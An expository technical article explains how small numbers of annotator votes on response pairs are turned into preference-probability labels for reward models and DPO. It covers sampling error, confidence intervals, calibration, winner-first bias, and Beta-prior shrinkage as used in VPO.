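# Preference probabilities estimated from vote counts: calibration and small samples

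## How annotators' votes become a preference probability

Developers commonly tune language models on human preferences. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward what people chose. When several people judge the same pair, they often disagree, and the split in their votes gives more information than the winner alone. Seven votes to three for the first response suggest a chance of about 70% that the next person would also pick it, and several training methods now use this kind of probability as their target. Paid votes are expensive, though, and datasets that collect more than one per pair usually collect five or fewer. A percentage computed from so few votes can be far from the one a thousand people would give.

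### One pair, one population

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes, among its examples of disagreement, a pair of responses to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response leaves the choice to personal preference in 53 words, while the other goes through a numbered list of factors in 356. The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compare each pair. Suppose three of the four preferred the short answer.

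Those four votes are evidence about the true preference probability, p: the chance that a randomly drawn member of the target population prefers the first response of the pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, write it as

$$p(x,y_1,y_2)=\Pr_{i\sim\mathcal N}\left[\,y_1\succ_i y_2\mid x\,\right],$$

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, 𝒩 is the population, and y₁ ≻ᵢ y₂ means that person i prefers y₁. Each person may hold a perfectly definite opinion. The chance enters through the draw of the person.

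So p has a value only for a specified population. For the necklace pair, it might be 0.9 among people reading on a phone and 0.4 among people who enjoy long gift guides, and both figures would be correct. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes the population to be everyone who uses the language, and treats an annotator as a random draw from that group. Real annotators come from narrower pools. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an NVIDIA dataset, engaged about 1,000 people, all based in the United States. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the dataset's successor, drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and required relevant degrees for science questions and software experience for code.

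A p of 0.6 often reflects mixed tastes in the population rather than one right answer and some careless voters. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Length was a factor in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs they classified and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers who classified the causes agreed with each other only moderately.

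### Hard labels, vote shares and soft labels

A hard label assigns probability 1 to the winning response, so the three-to-one vote on the necklace pair becomes 1. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, describes hard labels as the more common way of handling disagreement among annotators. The vote share is the number of votes for the first response divided by all votes on the pair, here 0.75.

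A soft label is any target between 0 and 1 that estimates p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it this way and gives the average of several yes-or-no votes, or vote share, as one way to get it. Another soft label is the shrunk label, a vote share pulled toward one half by a prior, which is an assumption about how p varies across pairs before any votes come in. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. One annotator can then supply a soft label alone, but is now estimating other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

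Hard labels discard the size of the margin between two responses. In an example from *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024), a Reddit user asks why recipes contain so much sugar, and four replies have scores of 101, 15, 14 and 9. Hard labels treat the pair scoring 101 and 9 exactly like the pair scoring 15 and 14. If the scores are read as votes, the higher-scoring reply's share is 0.92 in the first pair and 0.52 in the second. The vote share, however, omits the total number of votes. Three votes out of four and 75 out of 100 both give 0.75, but the hundred votes give a much more precise estimate of the preference probability p.

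### From scores to probabilities and back

Training needs a link between these labels and something a model can compute. Nearly all of the work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r, and makes the preference probability depend only on the reward margin m, the difference between the two scores:

$$p=\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

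The function σ is the sigmoid. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1.10 gives 0.75, 2.20 gives 0.90, and 4.60 gives 0.99. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a derivation that assumes a response's worth on a given occasion is its score plus random noise of a fixed shape. The probability that the first response comes out ahead is then the sigmoid of the margin, the difference between the two scores. Because the noise is fixed, the model can represent a split vote only through a small margin. It gives a margin of zero both to two nearly identical answers and to two very different answers that split opinion evenly.

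The model also links the probabilities for different pairs, because score margins add. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then 90% must prefer A to C. Real populations may not follow this rule. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, so a Bradley-Terry model can miss p even with perfect labels. Instead of using a single score, Halpern and colleagues train several reward functions, each with a weight, and require the weighted share of functions favouring y₁ to match p.

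Developers use the Bradley-Terry link in two main ways. The first is to fit a reward model to the labelled pairs. This is a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one score. Developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no separate reward model and computes the score from the chatbot's own probabilities. The score of a response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability that the chatbot gives the response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to that model. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so raising the margin means making y₁ more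 likely relative to y₂ than it was at the start.

Both methods usually minimise the cross-entropy loss. With a general label q where the hard label would have a 1, the loss on one pair is

$$\ell(q,m)=-\,q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Setting q = 1 removes the second term and leaves the standard loss for a pair whose first response won. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − q, the model's probability minus the label, so training raises the margin when the probability is below the label, lowers it when the probability is above, and settles where the two are equal. For the necklace pair with q = 0.75, they are equal at a margin of 1.10. With q = 1 they are never equal, because σ(m) approaches 1 without reaching it. Cho and colleagues cite this as a reason that DPO margins keep growing during long training runs.

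### Unbiased and calibrated are different properties

An estimate q is unbiased if its average over repeated vote samples on the same pair equals p, that is, E[q | pair] = p. The vote share of randomly drawn annotators is unbiased for any number of votes, even one. For example, if p is 0.8, a single vote is 1 in 80% of draws and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.8.

A set of estimates across many pairs is calibrated if, for every value t in use, the average p among pairs with estimate q = t is t, or E[p | q = t] = t.

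An example shows the difference between unbiased and calibrated labels. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have p = 0.8, the other half have p = 0.2, and each pair gets one vote. Used as labels, the votes are unbiased. But four fifths of the pairs labelled 1 have p = 0.8 and one fifth have p = 0.2. Their average p is 0.68, so a label of 1 is badly overconfident. Replacing every 1 with 0.68 and every 0 with 0.32 makes the labels calibrated but biased, since the labels for a pair with p = 0.8 then average 0.61 over repeated votes. Labelling every pair 0.5 would also be calibrated in this dataset, but useless because it wouldn't distinguish between pairs.

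Papers measure calibration against different things. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with 100 annotators per item. The model trained on hard labels had a smaller calibration error than the one trained on soft labels when measured against the majority vote (0.036 against 0.098), but a larger one when measured against the full distribution of annotators' answers (0.090 against 0.031). A model that correctly puts 62% on an answer chosen by 62% of people counts as underconfident when the majority answer is treated as the only correct one. Halpern and colleagues' "pairwise calibration" is a different measure, the squared gap between the estimate and p, averaged over pairs. The all-0.5 labels above would fail it.

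"Reliable" is even less precise and can mean several things. It can mean that an estimate is close to p for this particular pair, which matters to somebody who wants to know how people feel about the necklace answers. An estimate from a single vote can't be close to p unless p is near 0 or 1. "Reliable" can also mean that the estimates are calibrated, or right on average across pairs. Calibrated estimates can still have large errors on individual pairs.

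Whether the labels are good enough to train on depends on the loss, the number of pairs and the test, as well as on the labels themselves. With one vote on each of 100,000 pairs, there is too little data to estimate the probability for any single pair, but a reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs can average over them. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref with either majority labels or vote shares, and which did better depended on the benchmark. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P (57.1% against 59.3%).

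### How many votes the main datasets hold

Researchers in this area often use the same few datasets, and not all of them contain votes in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) pairs Reddit comments. According to the dataset card, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one, so the number of voters is unknown, and nobody was asked to compare the two comments. In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's model GPT-4, rather than human annotators, scored each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including truthfulness and helpfulness.

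| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Kind of voter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | No fixed number; each comment has a net score of 2 or more | Reddit users in 18 forums | Stanford |
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | Human annotators | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 3 to 5 (mean 3.41), of which 3 kept | About 1,000 US-based annotators | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists | Wang and colleagues |
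| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | None; scores instead | GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |

The "3 kept" in the HelpSteer rows matters a good deal to anyone estimating a probability. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure used for HelpSteer2. Annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team kept the three most similar answers on each pair, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped pairs whose three closest answers were still too far apart, such as a pair with −3, −1, 2 and 3. They also left pairs that rounded to 0, such as one with −1, −1 and 1, out of training as low-confidence cases. These steps raised Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement.

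This filtering is reasonable for picking winners, but it biases estimates of p because the remaining votes are no longer a random sample. If five annotators split three to two, all with slight preferences, the filter keeps the three who agree, and a true vote share of 0.6 becomes 1. The number of votes can also depend on the answers, as in HelpSteer2, where the team added two annotators only if the first three ratings disagreed strongly. An unbiased vote share has to be computed from the unfiltered answers, and Zhang and colleagues have released the individual annotations for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

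### Four views on what to do with the votes

Some researchers, including Cho and colleagues, would shrink the vote share. They argue that a few votes are weak evidence, so a label should start near one half and move toward the vote share as votes accumulate (they use a Beta prior for this). Others would use the raw votes. They assume, as Liu and colleagues do, that each answer is an unbiased draw, and argue that the loss can average out the errors across pairs without any correction to the labels. A third group would collect many votes on each pair, which Kohli's results support for some purposes. They argue that disagreement is information about the individual item, and that no adjustment applied equally to all items can recover it. Sceptics argue that votes may measure the wrong quantity however many there are, for instance when Reddit users can see a comment's score before they vote or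 when GPT-4 is the only voter.

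## How far a vote share strays from the true preference when votes are few

How far chance can move a vote share from p is the same under all four views, which differ on what to do with the share. It depends only on p and the number of votes, provided each vote comes from a person drawn independently and at random from the target population.

### Sampling error by vote count

Count each vote as 1 if it goes to the first response and 0 if it goes to the second. A single vote then has mean p. It lies 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below the mean with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent votes add, so a total of n votes has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the vote share S and divides the variance by n². The standard error, which is the typical distance between S and p, is the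 square root of what remains:

$$\mathrm{SE}(S)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The formula also holds for people who waver. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models to predict human preferences as probabilities, assigns each person their own chance of picking a given response and defines p as the average of those chances over the population. Someone who would choose the short necklace answer on four days out of five contributes 0.8 to that average. As long as each annotator is drawn independently and votes once, the variance of the vote share is still p(1 − p)/n, so the sampling error is the same whether people are firm but divided or undecided, given the same p. If the votes are correlated, the error is usually larger.

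When the vote share S is roughly normally distributed, it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true preference p in about 95% of samples. This 95% margin is widest at p = 0.5.

| Votes | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% margin at p = 0.5 | 95% margin at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

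To find the number of votes that gives a chosen margin d, solve for n:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

At p = 0.5, a margin of 0.1 needs about 96 votes and a margin of 0.05 about 385, since halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Lopsided pairs need fewer votes, about 35 for a margin of 0.1 at p = 0.9, but nobody knows beforehand which pairs are lopsided. With 96 votes on each pair, MultiPref would hold 960,000 votes instead of 40,000.

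The first row of the table also shows the limits of the normal approximation. A margin of 0.57 around 0.5 runs from −0.07 to 1.07, but a vote share must be between 0 and 1. For three or four votes, it is better to list the possible outcomes and calculate the probability of each.

### What three votes can show

Three votes can produce only four shares: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If p is 0.7, none of them equals p. The chance of each split is as follows, with votes for the first response listed first.

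| p | 3–0 | 2–1 | 1–2 | 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 43.2% | 28.8% | 6.4% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

When 70% of the population prefers one option (p = 0.7), three random voters all choose it 34% of the time, giving a vote share of 1 instead of 0.7. The majority of the three chooses the less popular option 22% of the time, or 35% of the time at p = 0.6. Adding two voters helps only a little, since at p = 0.7 the majority of five is still wrong in 16% of samples. It takes about 15 votes to bring that down to 5%.

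A unanimous vote among three people is weak evidence that the population has a clear preference. If the population is evenly divided, three people will vote unanimously for either option a quarter of the time. A 3–0 vote for an option is only 2.7 times as likely when 70% of the population prefers it as when 50% does.

Replacing the three votes with their majority introduces a bias and doesn't remove the error. At p = 0.7, the majority label averages 0.784 over repeated samples, because the favourite is more likely to win a majority of three votes than a single vote.

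### Intervals for small counts

The textbook interval for p extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the vote share. Since p is unknown, the standard error formula uses the vote share in its place. After a 3–0 vote the share is 1, so the computed standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to the point 1. After a 2–1 vote the interval runs from 0.13 to 1.20, although p cannot exceed 1.

An interval's coverage is the percentage of repeated samples in which it contains p, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. With three votes, the textbook 95% interval has a coverage of 75% at p = 0.5, 63% at p = 0.7, and 24% at p = 0.9. It misses p whenever all three voters agree, which they usually do at p = 0.9.

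A few more votes do not reliably improve the coverage of the textbook interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage for many sample sizes. At p = 0.5, it was 89% with 10 observations, 95% with 17, and 92% with 40. Coverage varies erratically mainly because counts are whole numbers, so a small change in n or p can move an entire outcome inside or outside the interval. Skewness adds to the error when p is away from 0.5.

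Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in error bars for AI benchmark scores, where correct answers take the place of votes. They simulated 20,000 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations). Even with 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A Bayesian interval was one of two alternatives that did well at every size. The simulation drew its true values from the same prior that the Bayesian interval used, which guarantees good average coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the textbook one.

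The other was the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and needs no prior. It tests every candidate value of p, using the standard error that the candidate itself implies, and keeps those for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|S-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When all n votes agree, the 95% Wilson interval for the true preference p reduces to p ≥ n/(n + 3.84). With three votes, the lower limit is 3/6.84, or about 0.44. If p were 0.44, the observed share of 1 would be 0.56 too high, which is just within 1.96 standard errors.

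The exact Clopper–Pearson interval uses the true probability of each count instead of a normal approximation. It excludes a value of p only if a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have a probability below 2.5%. After a 3–0 vote, the lower limit is the value of p for which p³ = 0.025, or about 0.29.

| Vote | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 1.00 |
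| 2–1 | 0.13 to 1.20 | 0.21 to 0.94 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 3–1 | 0.33 to 1.17 | 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
| 75–25 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.83 |

The 3–1 vote on the necklace pair is therefore compatible with anything from a clear majority for the long answer to near-unanimity for the short one. A 75–25 vote determines p to within about 0.08. Ruling out an even split takes four unanimous votes by the Wilson interval and six by the exact interval.

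The exact interval has at least 95% coverage whatever p is, but this makes it wider. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend, for 40 observations or fewer, either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with a particular standard prior. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95% when p is near 0 or 1. With three votes, it is 97% at p = 0.9 but only 86% at p = 0.95. The choice between the exact and Wilson intervals matters little here, since both cover most of the range from 0 to 1 after three votes.

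The midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is (votes for + 1.92)/(all votes + 3.84), roughly the vote share after adding two imaginary votes to each side. This midpoint is therefore a label already shrunk toward one half, even though the calculation uses no explicit prior.

### Why an unbiased share is overconfident

An interval describes the uncertainty about one pair, but training uses thousands of pairs, so the labels need to be calibrated. Labels made from single votes are unbiased but overconfident. Collecting three votes per pair reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

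Suppose a dataset contains pairs with p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in equal numbers, and each pair gets three votes. Take only the pairs that split 3–0. A pair has a chance of 0.3³ = 0.027 of landing in this group if its p is 0.3, a chance of 0.125 if its p is 0.5, and a chance of 0.343 if its p is 0.7. The average p in the group is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.027+0.5\times0.125+0.7\times0.343}{0.027+0.125+0.343}=\frac{0.3107}{0.495}\approx0.63.$$

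Among the pairs that split 3–0, the vote share is 1 but the average p is 0.63, and no pair in the dataset has a p above 0.7. Among the pairs that split 2–1, the share is 0.67 and the average p is 0.55. By symmetry, the average p is 0.45 after a 1–2 split and 0.37 after a 0–3 split. These averages are the calibrated values, and they range only from 0.37 to 0.63, while the shares range from 0 to 1.

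This is regression to the mean. A pair can reach 3–0 because its p is high, because the voters drawn happened to favour the first response, or both. Selecting the pairs with the highest shares selects for both, and the luck doesn't carry over to new voters. If three new people voted on each of the 3–0 pairs, 63% of the new votes would favour the first response. About 69% of these pairs have p = 0.7, but in a quarter the population is evenly split, and in 5% it prefers the other response.

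There is nothing special about these three values of p. Write the share as S = p + e, where e is the sampling error. Because S is unbiased, e averages zero at every p, so it is uncorrelated with p and the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}.$$

The covariance of p and S is then Var(p). But if the shares were calibrated, with the average p equal to S at every value of S, that covariance would be Var(S). The two are equal only if the sampling error has zero variance, which requires p to be exactly 0 or 1 for every pair. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, show more generally that, under squared error, an estimator that is both unbiased and equal to the average of the true value given the data must have no error.

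The same variances give the approximate size of the correction. The best linear prediction of p from S keeps a fraction Var(p)/Var(S) of the share's distance from the overall mean. In the example, Var(p) is 0.027 and the sampling error adds 0.074, so the fraction is 0.26, and about three quarters of the apparent distance from an even split is noise. The fraction rises to 0.54 with ten votes on each pair and to 0.92 with a hundred. Overconfidence shrinks as votes accumulate, but with the three to five votes per pair in the main datasets, it can account for most of a share's apparent distance from an even split.

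The error in a vote share depends on how the true preference, p, varies from pair to pair. If every p were either 0.1 or 0.9, in equal numbers, the average p after a 3–0 vote would be 0.90, so a share of 1 would be only slightly too high. After a 2–1 vote the average would be 0.82, so a share of 0.67 would be too low. A unanimous share is always overconfident unless everyone in the population agrees, but a split share can err in either direction. Across the whole dataset, shares are overconfident in the sense that they vary more than p does. The obvious remedy is to shrink them toward one half, by an amount that also depends on how p varies.

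*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found that vote shares were underconfident across 39 datasets of human annotations, with an average calibration error of about 12 percentage points. But it treated the majority's share as the probability that the majority matched an item's reference answer, not as an estimate of the true preference. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each annotator is independently right 70% of the time. After a vote of seven to three, the majority is right with probability 97%, well above its 70% share. In the dataset with p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the average p after the same vote is 0.63, below the share.

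The two results are compatible because a group's answer can be almost certainly correct even when its members are often wrong. As the crowd grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, while its share of the votes approaches the average annotator's accuracy. Singer and colleagues prove that in a large crowd this probability and this share can match only if annotators are, on average, almost always right. Similarly, a developer who only wants to know which response most people prefer can be more confident in the winner than its vote share indicates, though that share is typically too extreme as an estimate of p.

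### What changes when the winner comes first

Many preference datasets have one column for the chosen response and another for the rejected one. Cho and colleagues follow the same convention when they write the standard loss, assuming "without loss of generality" that the first response is the preferred one. This is harmless for the loss but not for a vote share, because if the order is decided after the votes are counted, the first response's share can never fall below one half.

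When a population is evenly divided and each pair gets three votes, a quarter of the pairs get a unanimous vote and a winner's share of 1. The rest split two to one, for a winner's share of 0.67. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.75, although the true preference is 0.5. With five votes the average is 0.69, with ten it is 0.62, and even with a hundred it is 0.54. The winner's share overstates the true preference most for close pairs. With three votes, it averages 0.79 when the true preference is 0.7 and 0.91 when the true preference is 0.9.

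No formula applied to the votes can remove this bias at every p. Any rule for three votes assigns one number to each of the four possible counts, so its average over repeated samples is a polynomial in p of degree at most three. The favourite's true share is ½ + |p − ½|, which no polynomial can match at every p because it has a corner at p = ½. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error, proves that |p − ½| has no unbiased estimator at any sample size and credits the underlying fact to Halmos (1946). More votes allow a polynomial of higher degree, which can fit the true share more closely but not exactly.

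Whether the inflation matters depends on the use. The cross-entropy loss with both of its terms is unaffected. Swapping the responses changes the margin from m to −m and the label from q to 1 − q, and

$$\ell(1-q,-m)=\ell(q,m),$$

so every pair contributes the same loss and the same training signal in either order. The shares are still overconfident, but sorting them has made them no worse. This breaks down if the code keeps only the first term, −q log σ(m), because the order then decides which response training pushes up.

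It also fails if the model has access to the order of the responses. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't use the order. A language model that is given both responses in one prompt and predicts which one people prefer can learn that the first always wins. Li and colleagues trained such a judge on every pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label flipped.

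Summary statistics are misleading in any case. In the dataset with p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the winner's share averages 0.78, which a data sheet might present as 78% support for the chosen responses. A new annotator would agree with the recorded winner only 58% of the time. The mistake can get back into training if a developer estimates how p varies across pairs from shares that have been sorted to put the winner first. Before sorting, the shares average 0.5, and pulling them toward that average reduces their overconfidence. After sorting, they average 0.78, so pulling a two-to-one share toward the average would raise the label above 0.67, even though the calibrated value is 0.55.

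## The case for shrinking vote shares toward a prior

Shrinking vote shares toward one half requires a rule for how far to move them. Cho and colleagues proposed one in October 2024 as part of Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO), a framework for training language models on vote counts. They start with a prior for p, update it with the votes on the pair, and use the posterior mean as the label.

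With one imaginary vote on each side, VPO's rule is Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the eighteenth century. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (February 2024) had already applied Bayesian methods to crowd preferences for language models. It describes a reward model trained on the distribution of annotators' satisfaction levels, with Bayesian updates for new votes and a smoothing step to reduce overconfidence. VPO is simpler because it turns two vote counts into one label, which can be used directly in an existing loss such as DPO's.

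### Deriving the label

The prior in VPO is a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with both of its parameters set to the same number c:

$$f(p)\propto p^{\,c-1}(1-p)^{\,c-1},\qquad c>0.$$

Both parameters equal c because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Swapping the responses turns p into 1 − p, so a prior that doesn't depend on the order must give both values the same density. At c = 1 the density is flat. A larger c concentrates the prior around one half, while a c below 1 shifts it toward 0 and 1.

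Now suppose v₁ people vote for the first response and v₂ for the second. If the votes are independent, the probability of that result follows the binomial distribution and is proportional to

$$p^{\,v_1}(1-p)^{\,v_2}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood. The exponents add, giving the posterior, which is the distribution of p after the votes:

$$f(p\mid v_1,v_2)\propto p^{\,v_1+c-1}(1-p)^{\,v_2+c-1}.$$

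The posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters v₁ + c and v₂ + c. The prior has the same effect as c extra votes on each side, which is why c is called a pseudo-count.

Training needs a single number. Cho and colleagues considered drawing a fresh value from the posterior each time the model trained on the pair, but chose the posterior mean to avoid the extra randomness. This costs nothing on average, since the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label and its average over many draws equals its value at the mean. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b has mean a/(a + b), so the label is

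$$q=\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}.$$

The mean is also the label with the smallest expected squared error. For any candidate q,

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(q-p)^2\mid v_1,v_2\right]=\left(q-\mathrm{E}[p\mid v_1,v_2]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(p\mid v_1,v_2).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero when q equals the posterior mean.

With n for the total number of votes and S for the vote share v₁/n, the same label is a weighted average of the share and one half:

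$$q=\frac{n}{n+2c}\,S+\frac{2c}{n+2c}\cdot\frac12.$$

At c = 1, one half has a weight of 67% after one vote, 40% after three, 17% after ten and 2% after a hundred. The vote share S has the remaining weight, n/(n + 2c). If p follows this Beta distribution, that weight equals Var(p)/Var(S), which is the weight on S in the best linear prediction of p. So under a Beta prior, the best linear prediction is also the best prediction of any kind.

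### What shrinkage gains and what it costs

The shrunk label is the average p given the votes, so it is calibrated if p varies across pairs as the prior assumes. It is also biased, because its average over repeated samples of n votes from the same pair is (np + c)/(n + 2c) rather than p. For a pair with p = 0.7, three votes and c = 1, that average is 0.62.

Accepting this bias reduces the total error. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of the shrunk label at c = 1 is n/(n + 2) times that of the raw share, a reduction of 40% with three votes, 17% with ten and 2% with a hundred. These figures are averages across pairs. With three votes, shrinking reduces the error when p is between about 0.12 and 0.88 and increases it outside that range. If everyone in the population prefers the same response, the raw share is exactly right, but the shrunk label from three votes is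 0.80.

Calibration depends on choosing a suitable c. In the dataset with p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, setting c = 1 gives a 3–0 vote a label of 0.80, still well above the calibrated value of 0.63. A label of 0.63 would require a c of about 4.2.

### Large counts and small ones

Cho and colleagues illustrate the formula with three pairs of scores, which they treat as votes. The table adds some smaller counts and the 75–25 vote, all at c = 1.

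| Votes | Hard label | Vote share | Shrunk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101–9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 15–14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 14–9 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 75–25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3–1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2–1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3–0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1–0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Their examples, in the first three rows, support soft labels better than they support shrinkage. Cho and colleagues describe the 0.60 for the 14–9 pair as a moderate preference that reflects insufficient evidence. But the raw share is already 0.61, so the prior has hardly changed it. Almost all the difference from the hard label comes from counting the minority's votes.

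Shrinkage matters in the lower rows, which are closer to what paid annotation produces. The 3–1 vote on the necklace pair becomes 0.67 while the 75–25 vote stays at 0.75, so the total number of votes now affects the label. The label still doesn't fully reflect that number, because a single vote also gives 0.67 even though its posterior is wider (a standard deviation of 0.24, against 0.18 for the 3–1 vote). The loss uses only the mean, so a pair with one vote has the same influence on training as a pair with a 3–1 vote.

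### Adaptive label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common way to stop a classifier from becoming overconfident. In its simplest form for preference pairs, the developer replaces every hard label of 1 with 1 − ε, using the same small ε throughout the dataset. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, does this, assuming that a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong.

Cho and colleagues call their method "adaptive label smoothing" because the vote counts set a separate ε for each pair. At c = 1, the 101–9 pair gets an ε of 0.09 and the 15–14 pair gets 0.48. Putting these labels into the general cross-entropy loss gives VDPO, their version of DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) fits the reward margin to a fixed target by squared error. Their version, VIPO, uses a smaller target for pairs with a closer vote.

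Experiments on a different task show that a fixed ε can't fit both clear and ambiguous items well. Kohli divided sentence pairs into thirds by how much 100 annotators disagreed about them, then measured how far each model's predictions were from the annotators' answers using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. A model trained with 30% smoothing scored 0.177 on every third. One trained on the annotators' actual distributions scored 0.121 on the clearest third and 0.167 on the most ambiguous. Raising the smoothing to 50% improved the score on the most ambiguous third to 0.143 but worsened it on the clearest third to 0.265.

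The number of votes per pair limits how much VPO can adapt its smoothing. With c = 1 and one vote per pair, every winner gets the label 0.67, so VDPO is the same as cDPO with ε = 1/3. With three votes per pair, VDPO has two levels of smoothing, 0.2 for a unanimous vote and 0.4 for a split one.

### The experiments

Cho and colleagues trained two models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, on the Reddit comments in SHP. Both had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. The team took at most five pairs from each post, used each comment's net score as its vote count, and trained for one pass over the data with β = 0.1 and c = 1.

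To test the trained models, they had each one answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaFarm, a standard set of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each answer with one from the same model before preference training, so a win rate of 50% means preference training made no difference. The error figures below were reported with the results.

| Training method | Pythia 2.8B win rate | LLaMA 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
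| DPO | 55.92% ± 1.46 | 32.66% ± 1.45 |
| VDPO | 57.05% ± 1.48 | 55.42% ± 1.56 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 51.63% ± 1.50 | 34.97% ± 1.47 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.3 | 49.61% ± 1.49 | 52.12% ± 1.57 |
| IPO | 56.35% ± 1.47 | 51.88% ± 1.57 |
| VIPO | 56.49% ± 1.48 | 51.69% ± 1.54 |

VDPO leads DPO by 1.1 percentage points on Pythia, which is within the error. On LLaMA it leads by almost 23 points, mainly because DPO made the model much worse than it was at the start. Cho and colleagues attribute DPO's poor outputs to overfitting as its margins kept growing. Uniform smoothing with ε = 0.3 recovers 19 of those 23 points without using any vote counts. VDPO's remaining lead of 3.3 points is about one and a half times the combined error, assuming the two errors are independent.

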